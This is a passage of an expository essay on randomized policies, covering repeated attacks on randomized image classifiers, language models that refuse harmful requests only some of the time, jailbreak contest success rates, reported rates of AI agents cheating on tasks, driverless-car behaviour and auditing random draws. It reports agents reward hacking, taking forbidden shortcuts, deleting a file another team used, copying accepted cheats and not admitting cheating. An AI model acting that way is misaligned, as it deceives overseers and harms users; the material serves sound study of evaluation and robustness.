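An entropy bonus conflicts with a strict safety limit, because the bonus never lets the probability of an available action fall to zero. Suppose a safe action has a reward of 0, a disastrous one has a reward of −10, and α is 1. The agent then chooses the disastrous action about once in 22,000 decisions, and has a 36 percent chance of choosing it at least once in 10,000. The designer can remove that action from the list before training, as McMahan and Zhu do with actions that might exceed a budget. Deploying only the most likely action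 would also prevent this disaster, but it would lose the protection of randomizing. In the example with rewards of 2 and 1, the agent would always take action A, and its guarantee would fall from 1.62 to 1.31.

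## Attackers who can try again: image classifiers and language models

An agent that takes a disastrous action once in 22,000 decisions may run for a long time without harm if its situations arise by chance. But an attacker can keep putting it in the same situation until it randomly picks the disastrous action. Image classifier researchers ran into this problem after several proposed randomness as a defence.

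An *image classifier* is a program that gives a picture a label, such as "truck" or "frog". An attacker can often make it give the wrong label by changing the picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. To test a defence, researchers let an attack program change each test picture within a set limit. The share of pictures the classifier still labels correctly is its *accuracy under attack*. In the standard defence, *adversarial training*, the classifier learns from pictures that an attack program has changed. Most of the tests described here use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories.

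### Drawing a classifier by lot

In 2020 the case for randomness looked strong. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) modelled attack and defence as a game where one side chooses a classifier and the other chooses how to change the pictures. They proved that if the attacker is penalised even slightly for changing pictures, the game has no equilibrium in which both sides use deterministic policies, because every classifier has a best attack, and some other classifier would do better against that attack. They also proved that for every deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better on average against the worst attack.

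They then built such a lottery from two classifiers, one trained in the standard way and the other trained on pictures changed to fool the first, and drew one of the two for each picture. On CIFAR-10, the lottery's accuracy under attack was 55 percent, compared with 42 percent for adversarial training alone.

Two years later, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the test had been too weak. The attack program looked for a change that would do well against an average of the two classifiers. If one change would fool the first classifier and a quite different change would fool the second, the program could settle on something in between that fooled neither. Dbouk and Shanbhag wrote an attack program that considers each classifier in turn, and repeated the test on four collections of pictures. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent:

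| Pictures | One classifier | Lottery, old test | Lottery, new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 24.3 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

The lottery did worse than the single classifier in every case. It chose the first classifier about 90 percent of the time, and under the new test the best policy was to always choose it.

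Lotteries built in other ways had the same weakness. In one set of three classifiers, each correctly labelled about 87 percent of the pictures that the attack program had changed to fool one of the others. Choosing among the three with equal probability gave an accuracy of 43.4 percent under the old test but only 14.9 percent under the new one. These results are consistent with the theorem that some lottery beats any given classifier, but they show that Pinot and colleagues had not found such a lottery.

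### When a lottery over two classifiers helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when choosing at random between two classifiers is better than using either alone. Let e₁ and e₂ be the shares of pictures on which an attacker can fool the first and the second classifier. Let r be the share on which the attacker can fool each classifier separately but cannot fool both with the same change.

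On those last pictures the attacker is playing matching pennies. It has to guess which classifier will come up, and a fair coin makes it wrong half the time. On pictures where one change fools both classifiers, the coin makes no difference. On pictures where the attacker can fool only one of them, the coin gives a result halfway between the two. The average error with a fair coin is therefore

(e₁ + e₂ − r)/2,

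which is lower than the better classifier's error exactly when r is greater than the difference between e₁ and e₂.

Suppose an attacker can fool one classifier on 50 percent of pictures and the other on 54 percent. If r is 10 percent, choosing between them with a fair coin lowers the error to 47 percent. If r is 2 percent, the coin gives an error of 51 percent, so the defender should always use the better classifier. Choosing with unequal probabilities can't beat both the fair coin and the better classifier. As the probability of choosing the first classifier moves from one half towards 0 or 1, the average error changes at a constant rate, so its lowest point is either at one half or at an end.

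This explains why the 2020 lottery failed. An attacker could fool its second classifier on every picture and its first on 54.3 percent of pictures in the CIFAR-10 test above. For the coin to help, r would have had to exceed 45.7 percent, which means that for most of the pictures where the attacker could fool either classifier, no single change could have fooled both. In practice, a change that fools one classifier often fools others too.

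With more classifiers, the lottery's error is never higher than that of its worst member. If M classifiers each have error e, the lottery's error is at least e/M, so five classifiers that each fail on 58 percent of attacked pictures could in theory get the error down to about 12 percent. Dbouk and Shanbhag designed a method to train classifiers with different weaknesses, and with five of them the error fell from 58 percent to about 53 percent.

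A deterministic combination can do better than a lottery when the defender can afford it. Suppose an attacker can fool any one of three classifiers but never two at once. Choosing one at random gives a wrong label a third of the time, while a majority vote of all three is always right. The vote takes three times as much computing. On CIFAR-10, Dbouk and Shanbhag's lottery over four classifiers came within 0.1 percentage points of an earlier deterministic method that runs four classifiers and averages their scores. The lottery did this with a quarter of the computing, so the main benefit of the draw was lower cost. (It also has a guarantee that averaging lacks, since an average of scores can be less robust than every classifier in it.)

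### Sending the same picture again

So far, the attacker has had one try per picture. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied attackers who can send the same picture many times. They called the resulting weakness the "Nag Factor", a term from research on children who keep asking until a parent gives in.

If a randomized classifier labels a picture correctly with probability p, and makes a new draw each time, the probability that it is right N times in a row is p^N. A classifier that is right 99 percent of the time on a picture has a 90 percent chance of being right 10 times in a row, but only a 37 percent chance of being right 100 times in a row. An attacker can therefore cause an error by resubmitting the same picture, without knowing anything about the classifier.

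Now suppose the defender fixes the seed, so that the classifier uses the same draw every time. There is a 99 percent chance that this draw labels the picture correctly, and if it does, sending the picture again is useless. But there is a 1 percent chance that it gives the wrong label, and then it always will. The average number of errors is the same in both cases:

| Same picture sent 1,000 times | New draw each time | Fixed draw |
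|---|---|---|
| Average number of errors | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one error | more than 99.99% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are errors | practically zero | 1% |

A fixed draw is safer when one error is enough to cause the harm, as when a forged photograph opens a door, but new draws are safer when the harm grows with the number of errors, as when a spammer tries to get the same advertisement past the filter in every mailbox. Fixing the draw doesn't help against an attacker with many different pictures. If a fixed draw has an independent 1 percent chance of failing on each of 100 pictures, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through, the same as with new draws.

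A defender could try to get both kinds of protection by computing the seed from a secret key and the picture. The same picture would then always get the same draw, and the attacker could not predict it. The attacker could still get a new draw by changing one pixel, so the defender would also need to limit the number of tries.

### Whether fixed noise is easier to attack

Fixing the random draw might also help an attacker by giving them a fixed target to study. Lucas and colleagues tested this on three defences that add random noise to pictures. They used the same standard program to attack the original version of each defence and a version that used the same noise every time, then compared the results.

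The first defence, *randomized smoothing*, adds different noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common label. With five or more copies (the published defence uses 100), the fixed and random versions were equally hard to attack. When the attacker could resend pictures, the random version did worse, even with 100 copies. The second defence adds noise and then adjusts the picture to look more like the ones it learned from. Its fixed and random versions performed almost identically.

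The third, *DiffPure*, adds noise and then uses an image-generating network to clean it off, in the hope of removing the attacker's changes as well. Here, changing the noise raised accuracy under attack from 67 percent with one fixed pattern to 83 percent with two patterns used in turn and 88 percent with new noise each time. Three patterns used in turn did as well as new noise.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's protection comes from the cleaning, since the fixed version kept about three-quarters of the accuracy. The 21-point loss is still large, and is the paper's clearest evidence that fixing the noise can hurt a defender. The result with three patterns suggests that variety matters more than unpredictability, since a cycle of three is predictable. But the attack program was not designed to exploit the cycle, and the airport police's old checkpoint rotation also worked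 until someone looked for the pattern.

Randomized smoothing also loses its formal guarantee when the defender fixes the noise. Under the guarantee, no change below a certain size can alter the label, except with a small probability. This depends on treating the classifier's labels for the noisy copies as a fresh random sample of its labels for nearby pictures. An attacker who knows the noise in advance can choose a picture to suit it, so the labels are no longer such a sample. In the tests, knowing the noise didn't help attackers, but the defender can no longer prove that it won't.

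Lucas and colleagues also object that randomness makes weak defences look strong. They cite a 2018 defence that altered each picture at random before classifying it. Its designers reported that this made the classifier much more robust, but other researchers overcame it by including the same random alterations in their attack. The 2020 lottery had a similar history. A deterministic defence is easier to check, because a tester can try every point on a grid of small changes to see whether the usual attack programs have missed any weaknesses. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a randomized defence also test a deterministic version.

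### Turning a randomized classifier into a vote

A defender can often remove the randomness without relying on a single draw. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that fixes a number of draws in advance and takes a majority vote over them for every picture. Suppose a randomized classifier is right at least 60 percent of the time on each of a million altered versions of a picture. The chance that most of the fixed draws are wrong about any one version shrinks exponentially with the number of draws. With 1,000 draws, these chances add up to less than 1 percent over the million versions, so the vote is more than 99 percent likely to be right on all of them. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of versions.

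The vote can also make a classifier less accurate. If a randomized classifier is right only 40 percent of the time on some picture, a majority vote over many draws will almost always be wrong. Ahmadi and colleagues' theorem therefore gives no protection on pictures where the randomized classifier is right half the time or less. On the pictures where a coin toss between two classifiers helps most, each draw is right exactly half the time, so voting does not improve accuracy.

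Ahmadi and colleagues started from a defence that fills part of a classifier with random numbers. Under three kinds of attack, a vote of 11 classifiers with fixed random numbers was between 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points more accurate than a vote over 30 fresh draws of the numbers. Part of this gain probably came from training, because each of the 11 was trained with its own numbers. Under the most damaging attack, the fixed version was 63.0 percent accurate and the random one 62.5 percent. A set of attacks that is usually harder to withstand did less damage than this one, so the tests may not have found the most damaging changes to the images.

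### Language models that refuse only sometimes

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and drawing one at random. This makes its responses more varied, but nobody added the randomness to protect the model from attack. The user or operator can adjust the draw with a setting called *temperature*. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two words have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at temperature 1, the first word's probability rises to 88 percent at temperature 0.7 and 99 percent at 0.3. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely word.

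The first few words of a response can decide whether a model refuses a harmful request, so a model may refuse a request one time and help with it another. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often this happens in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model responded to each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model judged whether each response refused, partly helped or fully complied.

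On average across the four models, 7.8 percent of requests got mixed judgements on their five responses at temperature 0, and 19.4 percent did at temperature 1.

The 7.8 percent is surprising, since a model at temperature 0 should give the same response every time. Llama gave five identical responses to 73 percent of requests, and Qwen 2.5 to only 18 percent. The likely cause is that graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and one different word can change the rest of the response. Some of the variation also came from the judge, which gave different verdicts on identical text for at least 9 of the 81 requests on which Qwen 2.5 seemed to change its decision at temperature 0.

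Many of the changes concerned requests where the right answer is debatable. Of 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89 percent were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses got the same judgement. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable.

A single test can therefore mislead. For Llama, a single response agreed with the majority of all 20 92.5 percent of the time. When Larsen compared only responses at the same temperature, a single response agreed with the majority of five 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1.

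Judging a model by its majority response can understate the risk from an attacker who can ask again. A model that refuses a request 19 times out of 20 counts as refusing it, but someone who asks 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting help at least once. Average compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent, although decisions were least stable there. Larsen suggests that some responses at this temperature were too incoherent to help anyone. So a higher temperature can make it easier for a persistent attacker to get one harmful response, even if the model is no more harmful on average.

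In 454 combinations of model and request, about 13 percent of the total, the model complied at least once. Larsen estimated that for half of these, an attacker would need no more than two tries on average. This figure leaves out the harder cases. A model that complies with a request 1 percent of the time has only an 18 percent chance of complying at least once in 20 tries, so most such requests would not be among the 454.

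Larsen recommends low temperatures and voting for important decisions. Voting over newly sampled responses slows an attacker down but doesn't stop one. If a model refuses a request 80 percent of the time, a majority vote over three responses refuses it 90 percent of the time, and an attacker who asks 20 times has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At temperature 0, repeating the request in the same words helps the attacker much less, but the attacker can rephrase it, and any wording that works will usually keep working.

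The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than Larsen's and may behave differently. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the security startup Gray Swan, includes contests in which people try to get newer models to break their safety rules. In November 2026, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, a 0.3 percent success rate would give an attacker a 26 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 1,000.

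### How small failure rates add up

A failure that is rare in any one run can become likely over many runs, even without an attacker. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in N runs is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is close to pN while pN is small, and it reaches about 63 percent when N is 1/p.

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. One agent, for example, had to free up storage space and did so by deleting a large file that another team was still using. The table shows how the rates published in December 2026 would add up if runs were independent:

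| Model | Cheating rate per run | At least once in 10 runs | At least once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 10% | 67% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 57% | 99.98% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 87% | more than 99.99% |

If the user fears even a single case of cheating, a tenfold difference in cheating rate between models matters a great deal over ten runs but much less over several hundred. If each case of cheating adds to the harm, the tenfold difference remains. In 1,000 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat 8 times on average and Gemini 4 Neon 80 times.

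Rates also depend on the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity tasks and counted any attempt to take a forbidden shortcut. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the rates over 475 runs per model included 9.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4. At 9.1 percent, eight runs are more likely than not to include at least one attempt. AISI also found that the models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked and described it as wrong less than half the time, so users can't rely on asking the agent which runs to throw away.

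### When runs are not independent

The figure of 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra is exact only if every run has the same 0.8 percent chance of cheating. But 0.8 percent is an average over 25 scenarios. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the agent cheats in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. The average is still 0.8 percent, but the chance of at least one case in 100 runs now depends on what the runs are:

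| How a user spends 100 runs | Chance of at least one case | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Every run has a 0.8% chance | 55% | 0.8 |
| Four runs in each of the 25 scenarios | 59% | 0.8 |
| All 100 runs in one scenario, picked at random | 4% | 0.8 |

The last row describes a user who gives an agent the same kind of task every day. Most such users will never see the agent cheat, and a few will see it about once a week.

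In one Gray Swan contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and 2.8 percent of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance, someone who made 100 attempts would have had a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But the successes were unevenly spread. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, had any, and they averaged 133 each. Some of the others may have given up after a few tries, but the most likely explanation is that some people found a method that worked and used it repeatedly. The average rate is a poor guide to how often such an attacker will succeed.

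Agents that can see one another's work are not independent either. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The two groups might have differed in other ways, but Vaid controlled what the agents saw in other experiments. When agents were shown a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94 percent cheated too.

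Copying makes it more likely that many agents will cheat, but it doesn't change the chance that at least one will, since agents have nothing to copy until one of them cheats. If 256 agents each have a 0.8 percent chance of cheating unprompted, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent, whether or not they can see each other. On average, about two will cheat if they can't see each other, but if they can, the first case may lead to dozens more.

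Rejecting the cheat helps less than one might expect. Vaid found that 34 percent of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected. A team that throws out a bad result and tries again may therefore be more likely to get another, unless it also removes the first from its agents' shared record.

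## Robots and vehicles that people must anticipate

Randomness can make it harder for people to avoid colliding with a robot or a driverless car. Most people who meet one want what its operator wants, which is for everyone to get past safely. Unlike an attacker, who would use predictions of the agent's actions to do harm, a pedestrian uses them to keep out of the way.

### Two coins at a narrow crossing

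Suppose a vehicle and a pedestrian reach a crossing together, and each must either go or wait. If both go, they clash, and if both wait, they lose time for nothing. All is well if exactly one of them goes. A *convention*, a rule that both know and expect the other to follow, settles who it will be. "Vehicles wait for pedestrians" avoids every clash and every needless wait, and so does "pedestrians wait for vehicles". If each of them tosses a fair coin instead, something goes wrong half the time:

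| How they decide | Both go | Both wait |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle always waits and the pedestrian always goes | 0% | 0% |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 25% | 25% |
| The vehicle tosses a coin and the pedestrian always waits | 0% | 50% |
| Both obey a traffic light that picks one of them at random | 0% | 0% |

The traffic light's random draw is harmless because the two sides are partners and both see the result before they move. In matching pennies, randomizing is useless if the opponent sees the result first.

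Even a little randomness can spoil a convention. Suppose a clash does 100 units of harm, a needless wait does 5, and the vehicle waits with probability v. The average harm is 100(1 − v) if the pedestrian goes and 5v if the pedestrian waits. When v is 0.9, these are 10 and 4.5, so the pedestrian should wait, and nine times out of ten both stand still. Going is better only when v is above 20/21, or about 95 percent.

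A cooperative pedestrian, unlike the opponent in matching pennies, picks the move with the lower average loss. This loss is therefore zero when the vehicle always waits or always goes, and highest, at 4.76, when v is 20/21.

### Predictable and legible motion

Where there is no traffic light, people have to judge what a machine will do from how it moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that make this easier. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Motion is *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

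Moving predictably can conflict with showing a goal early. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand cup of two that stand close together. The direct path is the predictable one, but at first it looks much like the path to the left-hand cup. An arm that swings out to the right takes a less expected path but shows its goal sooner.

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe how a computer can plan both kinds of motion. It gives each path a cost, equal to half the integral of the squared speed, and the predictable path is the one with the lowest cost. For legible motion, the computer needs a model of the observer. If all goals seem equally likely at the start, the model gives goal G, after the arm has moved from S to Q, a probability proportional to

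e^(V(S) − V(Q)),

where V is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given position. A goal therefore becomes more likely as the remaining cost of reaching it falls. Suppose each cup costs 5 to reach from the start. If the direct path soon brings the remaining costs to 3 for the right-hand cup and 3.5 for the left, the observer gives the right-hand cup a probability of 62 percent. If a path that swings outwards brings them to 3.2 and 5.2, the probability is 88 percent. The legible path is the one that makes the probability of the true goal highest on average, with extra weight on the early part of the movement.

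### Making tea with a robot arm

Dragan, Bauman and colleagues compared these two kinds of motion with *functional* motion, which reaches the goal and avoids collisions but does nothing else for the observer. Their functional planner tried random arm positions until it found a path, so it could produce a different path each time.

Eighteen people filled tea orders with the robot. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and fetch the matching ingredients. Everyone worked with all three kinds of motion, in varying sequence, and every movement took the same time. The main comparison used the third of four tea orders, when the cups were close together and hard to tell apart.

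| Measure | Functional, compared with predictable | Legible, compared with predictable |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the cup | Longer | 33% shorter |
| Total time for the order | Longer | Slightly shorter (not significant) |
| Trust in the robot | Lower | No significant difference |
| Feeling of safety and comfort | Lower | No significant difference |

Legible motion saved little time overall, partly because some people who had guessed the cup early looked back to check their guess. Even so, 12 of the 18 participants preferred it.

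The study measured how safe people felt but didn't measure how often the arm hit anyone. Some people leaned away from the functional arm, but people mainly complained that they couldn't coordinate with it. One thought it was picking cups at random, and another said it "tricked me". Dragan and colleagues suggest that people may trust a robot too much in a laboratory.

For the functional condition, the researchers generated several paths, chose the one that gave the least clue to the goal, and showed it to every participant. This made the test harder than an average random path would have. The results show how much trouble a misleading movement can cause, but they can't show how much trouble it causes when a robot moves differently every time.

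One participant noticed that the cups came in the same order in each round, and identified the right one almost at once despite the functional motion. The participant could rely on the order instead of the motion, much as people at a crossing can rely on a convention.

### Driverless cars in ordinary traffic

A car can obey every traffic law and still surprise people. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, recalls that robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, used to wait at stop signs while others went first. That is legal, but most drivers expect others to take their turn. By late 2025 the cars drove far more forcefully. A Waymo manager said the company had made them "confidently assertive", according to a Futurism article that also mentioned illegal U-turns and cars rolling through crossings.

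Waymo says assertive cars blend in and are more predictable, according to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*. That makes sense if people expect a robotaxi to drive like a person, but the change surprised people who had learned the old behaviour. William Riggs, an engineering professor in San Francisco, saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, which robotic cars had not done before.

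*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) studied how drivers react when automated vehicles surprise them in merging traffic. Some participants called the vehicles aggressive or found them hard to read. All of them reported changing their own driving in response, and some sped up to merge in front. Drivers who react in different ways are also harder for the automated vehicle to predict.

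Waymo's cars still crash less often than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American research institute funded by insurers, found 68 percent fewer crashes per mile in four cities. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The advantage ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers'.

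These figures cover crashes that a person would normally report to the police, so they leave out near misses, such as when a cyclist swerves just in time. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, and disruption to emergency services.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators have begun to ask explicitly for predictable behaviour. In June 2026 the British government published ten draft safety principles that it will use to decide whether a self-driving vehicle may use public roads, according to its *Automated vehicles* (2026). One is that vehicles should "behave in a predictable manner", as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports.

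In the same month, a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules require a vehicle to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Shoosmiths, *UN automated driving regulation*). They also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) clarifies that a vehicle may still join a motorway or wait to turn, even though others have to adjust their speed. A long stop that kept anyone from passing would be harder to justify.

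Predictability has no obvious measure. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which proposes adding predictability to a leading vehicle safety standard, suggests comparing a vehicle's movements with those of human drivers. One measure it suggests is KL divergence, which is also used to measure how far training has moved a language model from the original.

This measure can favour random behaviour over predictable behaviour. Suppose half of human drivers stop for a pedestrian at a certain kind of crossing. A car that decides by tossing a fair coin has a divergence of 0 from human behaviour, the best possible score, although no pedestrian can tell whether it will stop. A car that always stops has a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69. To reward the second car, a test would have to measure how often observers correctly predict what that particular car will do.

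### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

Some people take advantage of a vehicle whose actions they can predict. In Planetizen's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, the researcher Adam Millard-Ball compares a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Today, pedestrians usually let cars go first, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. If every car reliably stops, pedestrians can step out whenever they like. The unpredictability of human drivers therefore already keeps people out of the road, but those drivers also cause crashes.

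A vehicle that gives way to everyone may never get through a crowd. Roboticists call this the *freezing robot problem*. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (Camara and Fox, 2022) cites a questionnaire, a model and an analysis of street videos that all suggest pedestrians may exploit such vehicles once they understand how the vehicles behave. *Wait or cross?* (2026) describes an Australian survey in which 493 people reported stronger intentions to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers.

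Drivers do it too. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports that one driver goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. Surveys of intentions and single anecdotes don't show how common this is, but they are consistent with the game's prediction.

### A small chance of not stopping

Fox and other researchers proposed a randomized answer in 2018, in a model called *Sequential Chicken*. A car and a pedestrian approach the same point, and at each step both choose at the same time whether to slow down and move one square or to move two. Slowing down loses time, but a collision is much worse. A computer solves the game by working backwards from the collision point. In the solution, each side's probability of slowing rises towards one half as they get closer, but there is always a small chance that neither gives way, and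 this risk makes some pedestrians wait.

Even a very small chance that the car won't stop can deter a pedestrian from stepping out. Suppose a pedestrian would otherwise have to wait 5 seconds, and would wait up to a million seconds to avoid a collision. Stepping out is then worse than waiting if the car fails to stop more than 5 times in a million.

A pedestrian would need 200,000 tries on average to meet one such refusal, so nobody would learn about the threat from experience. The operator would have to announce it, as police announce a campaign of checkpoints. Even then, the refusals would endanger people who weren't exploiting the vehicles. If a fleet has a million encounters a day, and in 1 percent of them a child or a distracted adult steps out regardless, the fleet would hit someone about every 20 days at a refusal rate of 5 in a million.

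Camara and Fox reject deliberate collisions as unethical and warn that a court might regard a resulting death as premeditated. Investigators would also need a record of the random draw to tell a programmed refusal from a fault. Camara and Fox suggest milder penalties, such as sounding the horn or driving uncomfortably close, but these have to be used more often. If a pedestrian minds the penalty only as much as losing 10 seconds, and waiting takes 5 seconds, the car must impose it at least half the time. It is also unclear whether a car may legally make members of the public uncomfortable on purpose.

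In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tried the model on a real vehicle for the first time. Twenty-seven people each crossed in front of it 20 times. Whenever the vehicle and the pedestrian were on course to meet, the vehicle chose at random every half-second whether to continue at full speed or slow to half. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 metres a second, the pedestrians had to take tiny steps, and a passenger could cut the power at any time.

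Pedestrians went first in 57 percent of the conflicts and the vehicle in the rest. Pedestrians became more likely to give way as they got closer, and the model fitted this pattern well. In the best fit, however, a collision was only as bad for a pedestrian as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox suggest that people were avoiding an uncomfortable near miss as much as a real collision, or trusted the passenger to stop the vehicle. The passenger did so three times, and each time the pedestrian admitted to testing the safety system.

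The experiment shows that people negotiate with such a vehicle roughly as the model predicts. It doesn't show that the random draws helped, because it included no comparison with a vehicle that always gave way or one that followed a fixed rule for taking turns. It also couldn't test the threat of a serious collision, since everyone knew someone was there to prevent one.

This scheme uses randomness mainly because a collision is such an excessive penalty that the car can threaten it only rarely. If a horn blast bothers pedestrians slightly more than waiting does, the car can sound its horn every time someone pushes in, without randomizing. People who cross when it is their turn would then know exactly what to expect. In Camara and Fox's virtual-reality tests, where participants could be hit without being hurt, people preferred a vehicle that made its decisions quickly.

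## Reconstructing and checking a random decision afterwards

Suppose a ticket inspector is meant to choose a line at random each day, line 1 with probability 0.7 and line 2 with probability 0.3, and rides line 1 five days in a row. No one can tell from the record alone whether anything went wrong, because correct random draws would produce that week about one time in six. Five days in a row on line 2 would happen only about once in 400 weeks, but even that wouldn't prove a fault, since the policy allows it.

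The inspector's supervisor may want to know what the inspector did, whether the draws were honest, and whether 0.7 and 0.3 were acceptable probabilities. A log of trips shows what the inspector did. To show later that nobody chose the result of a draw or repeated it, someone has to prepare before the draw. To judge the probabilities, the supervisor must either read them or estimate them from many runs. A deterministic policy has no draw to check, and a single run shows what the agent does in a given situation.

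### How many runs an auditor needs

An auditor can read the airport police's probabilities from their scheduling program, but a language model's chance of doing something harmful isn't written in its code. The auditor has to estimate it by running the model many times and counting how often it does something harmful.

If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in N runs is (1 − p)^N. An auditor who sees no failures can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any p that makes this chance smaller than 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives p of roughly 3/N. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate could still be about 0.1 percent, or 1,000 failures in a million runs.

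To tell a failure rate p₀ from a higher rate p₁, the auditor needs about

N = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

runs, accepting a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 10 percent chance of missing the higher rate. For rates of 1 and 2 percent, N is about 1,200. The auditor would expect 12 failures at the lower rate and 24 at the higher one, and would raise the alarm at about 18. Comparing two agents whose rates are both unknown takes about 2,500 runs of each. These figures assume a new draw every time. Running a classifier with a fixed seed 3,000 times on the same picture gives the auditor only one observation.

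Counting is also a slow way to catch cheating. Suppose the inspector dislikes line 2 and swaps enough mornings to raise line 1's share from 70 to 75 percent. By the same formula, the supervisor would need about 685 working days of records, or nearly three years, to detect this reliably.

### Committing to a seed in advance

Cryptography can expose a single swapped morning by using a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Anyone who has the text can compute its fingerprint, but there is no known practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint, or to recover the text from the fingerprint if the text is too unpredictable to guess. Publishing the fingerprint of a secret is a *cryptographic commitment*, which works like leaving a sealed envelope with a witness.

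The transport company could use a commitment as follows:

1. Before the month begins, it picks a long random seed and publishes the seed's fingerprint. It also publishes its rule: ride line 1 if the day's number is below 0.7, and otherwise line 2.
2. Each morning, a computer hashes the seed together with the date and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.41, the inspector rides line 1.
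3. At the end of the month, the company publishes the seed. Anyone can now check it against the fingerprint, recompute each day's number and compare the results with the log of trips.

During the month, fare dodgers can't work out where the inspector will be. Afterwards, the company can't pretend that a draw came out differently.

Publishing the seed reveals the whole month at once, so a passenger who complains on the 3rd must wait until the 31st for an answer, unless the company uses a separate seed for each day. A *verifiable random function*, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced in 1999, avoids the wait. The company keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For each date, it uses the secret key to compute a number and a proof that no other number would be correct for that date. Anyone with the public key can check the proof, which doesn't help them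 predict the numbers for other dates. Airport police could use this to prove on Monday night that Monday's patrol followed the draw, without revealing Tuesday's patrol.

If the probabilities must stay secret too, the police can commit to the whole rule. A *zero-knowledge proof* can then show that a schedule followed from the committed rule and seed without revealing either.

### Stolen seeds, discarded draws and missing inputs

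An attacker who steals the seed can predict every remaining draw, and the check at the end of the month will still succeed, because it tests only whether the company kept to its seed. Frequent seed changes limit the damage. The seed must also be long, because a fare dodger could find a short one by computing the fingerprint of every possible seed, without watching any trips.

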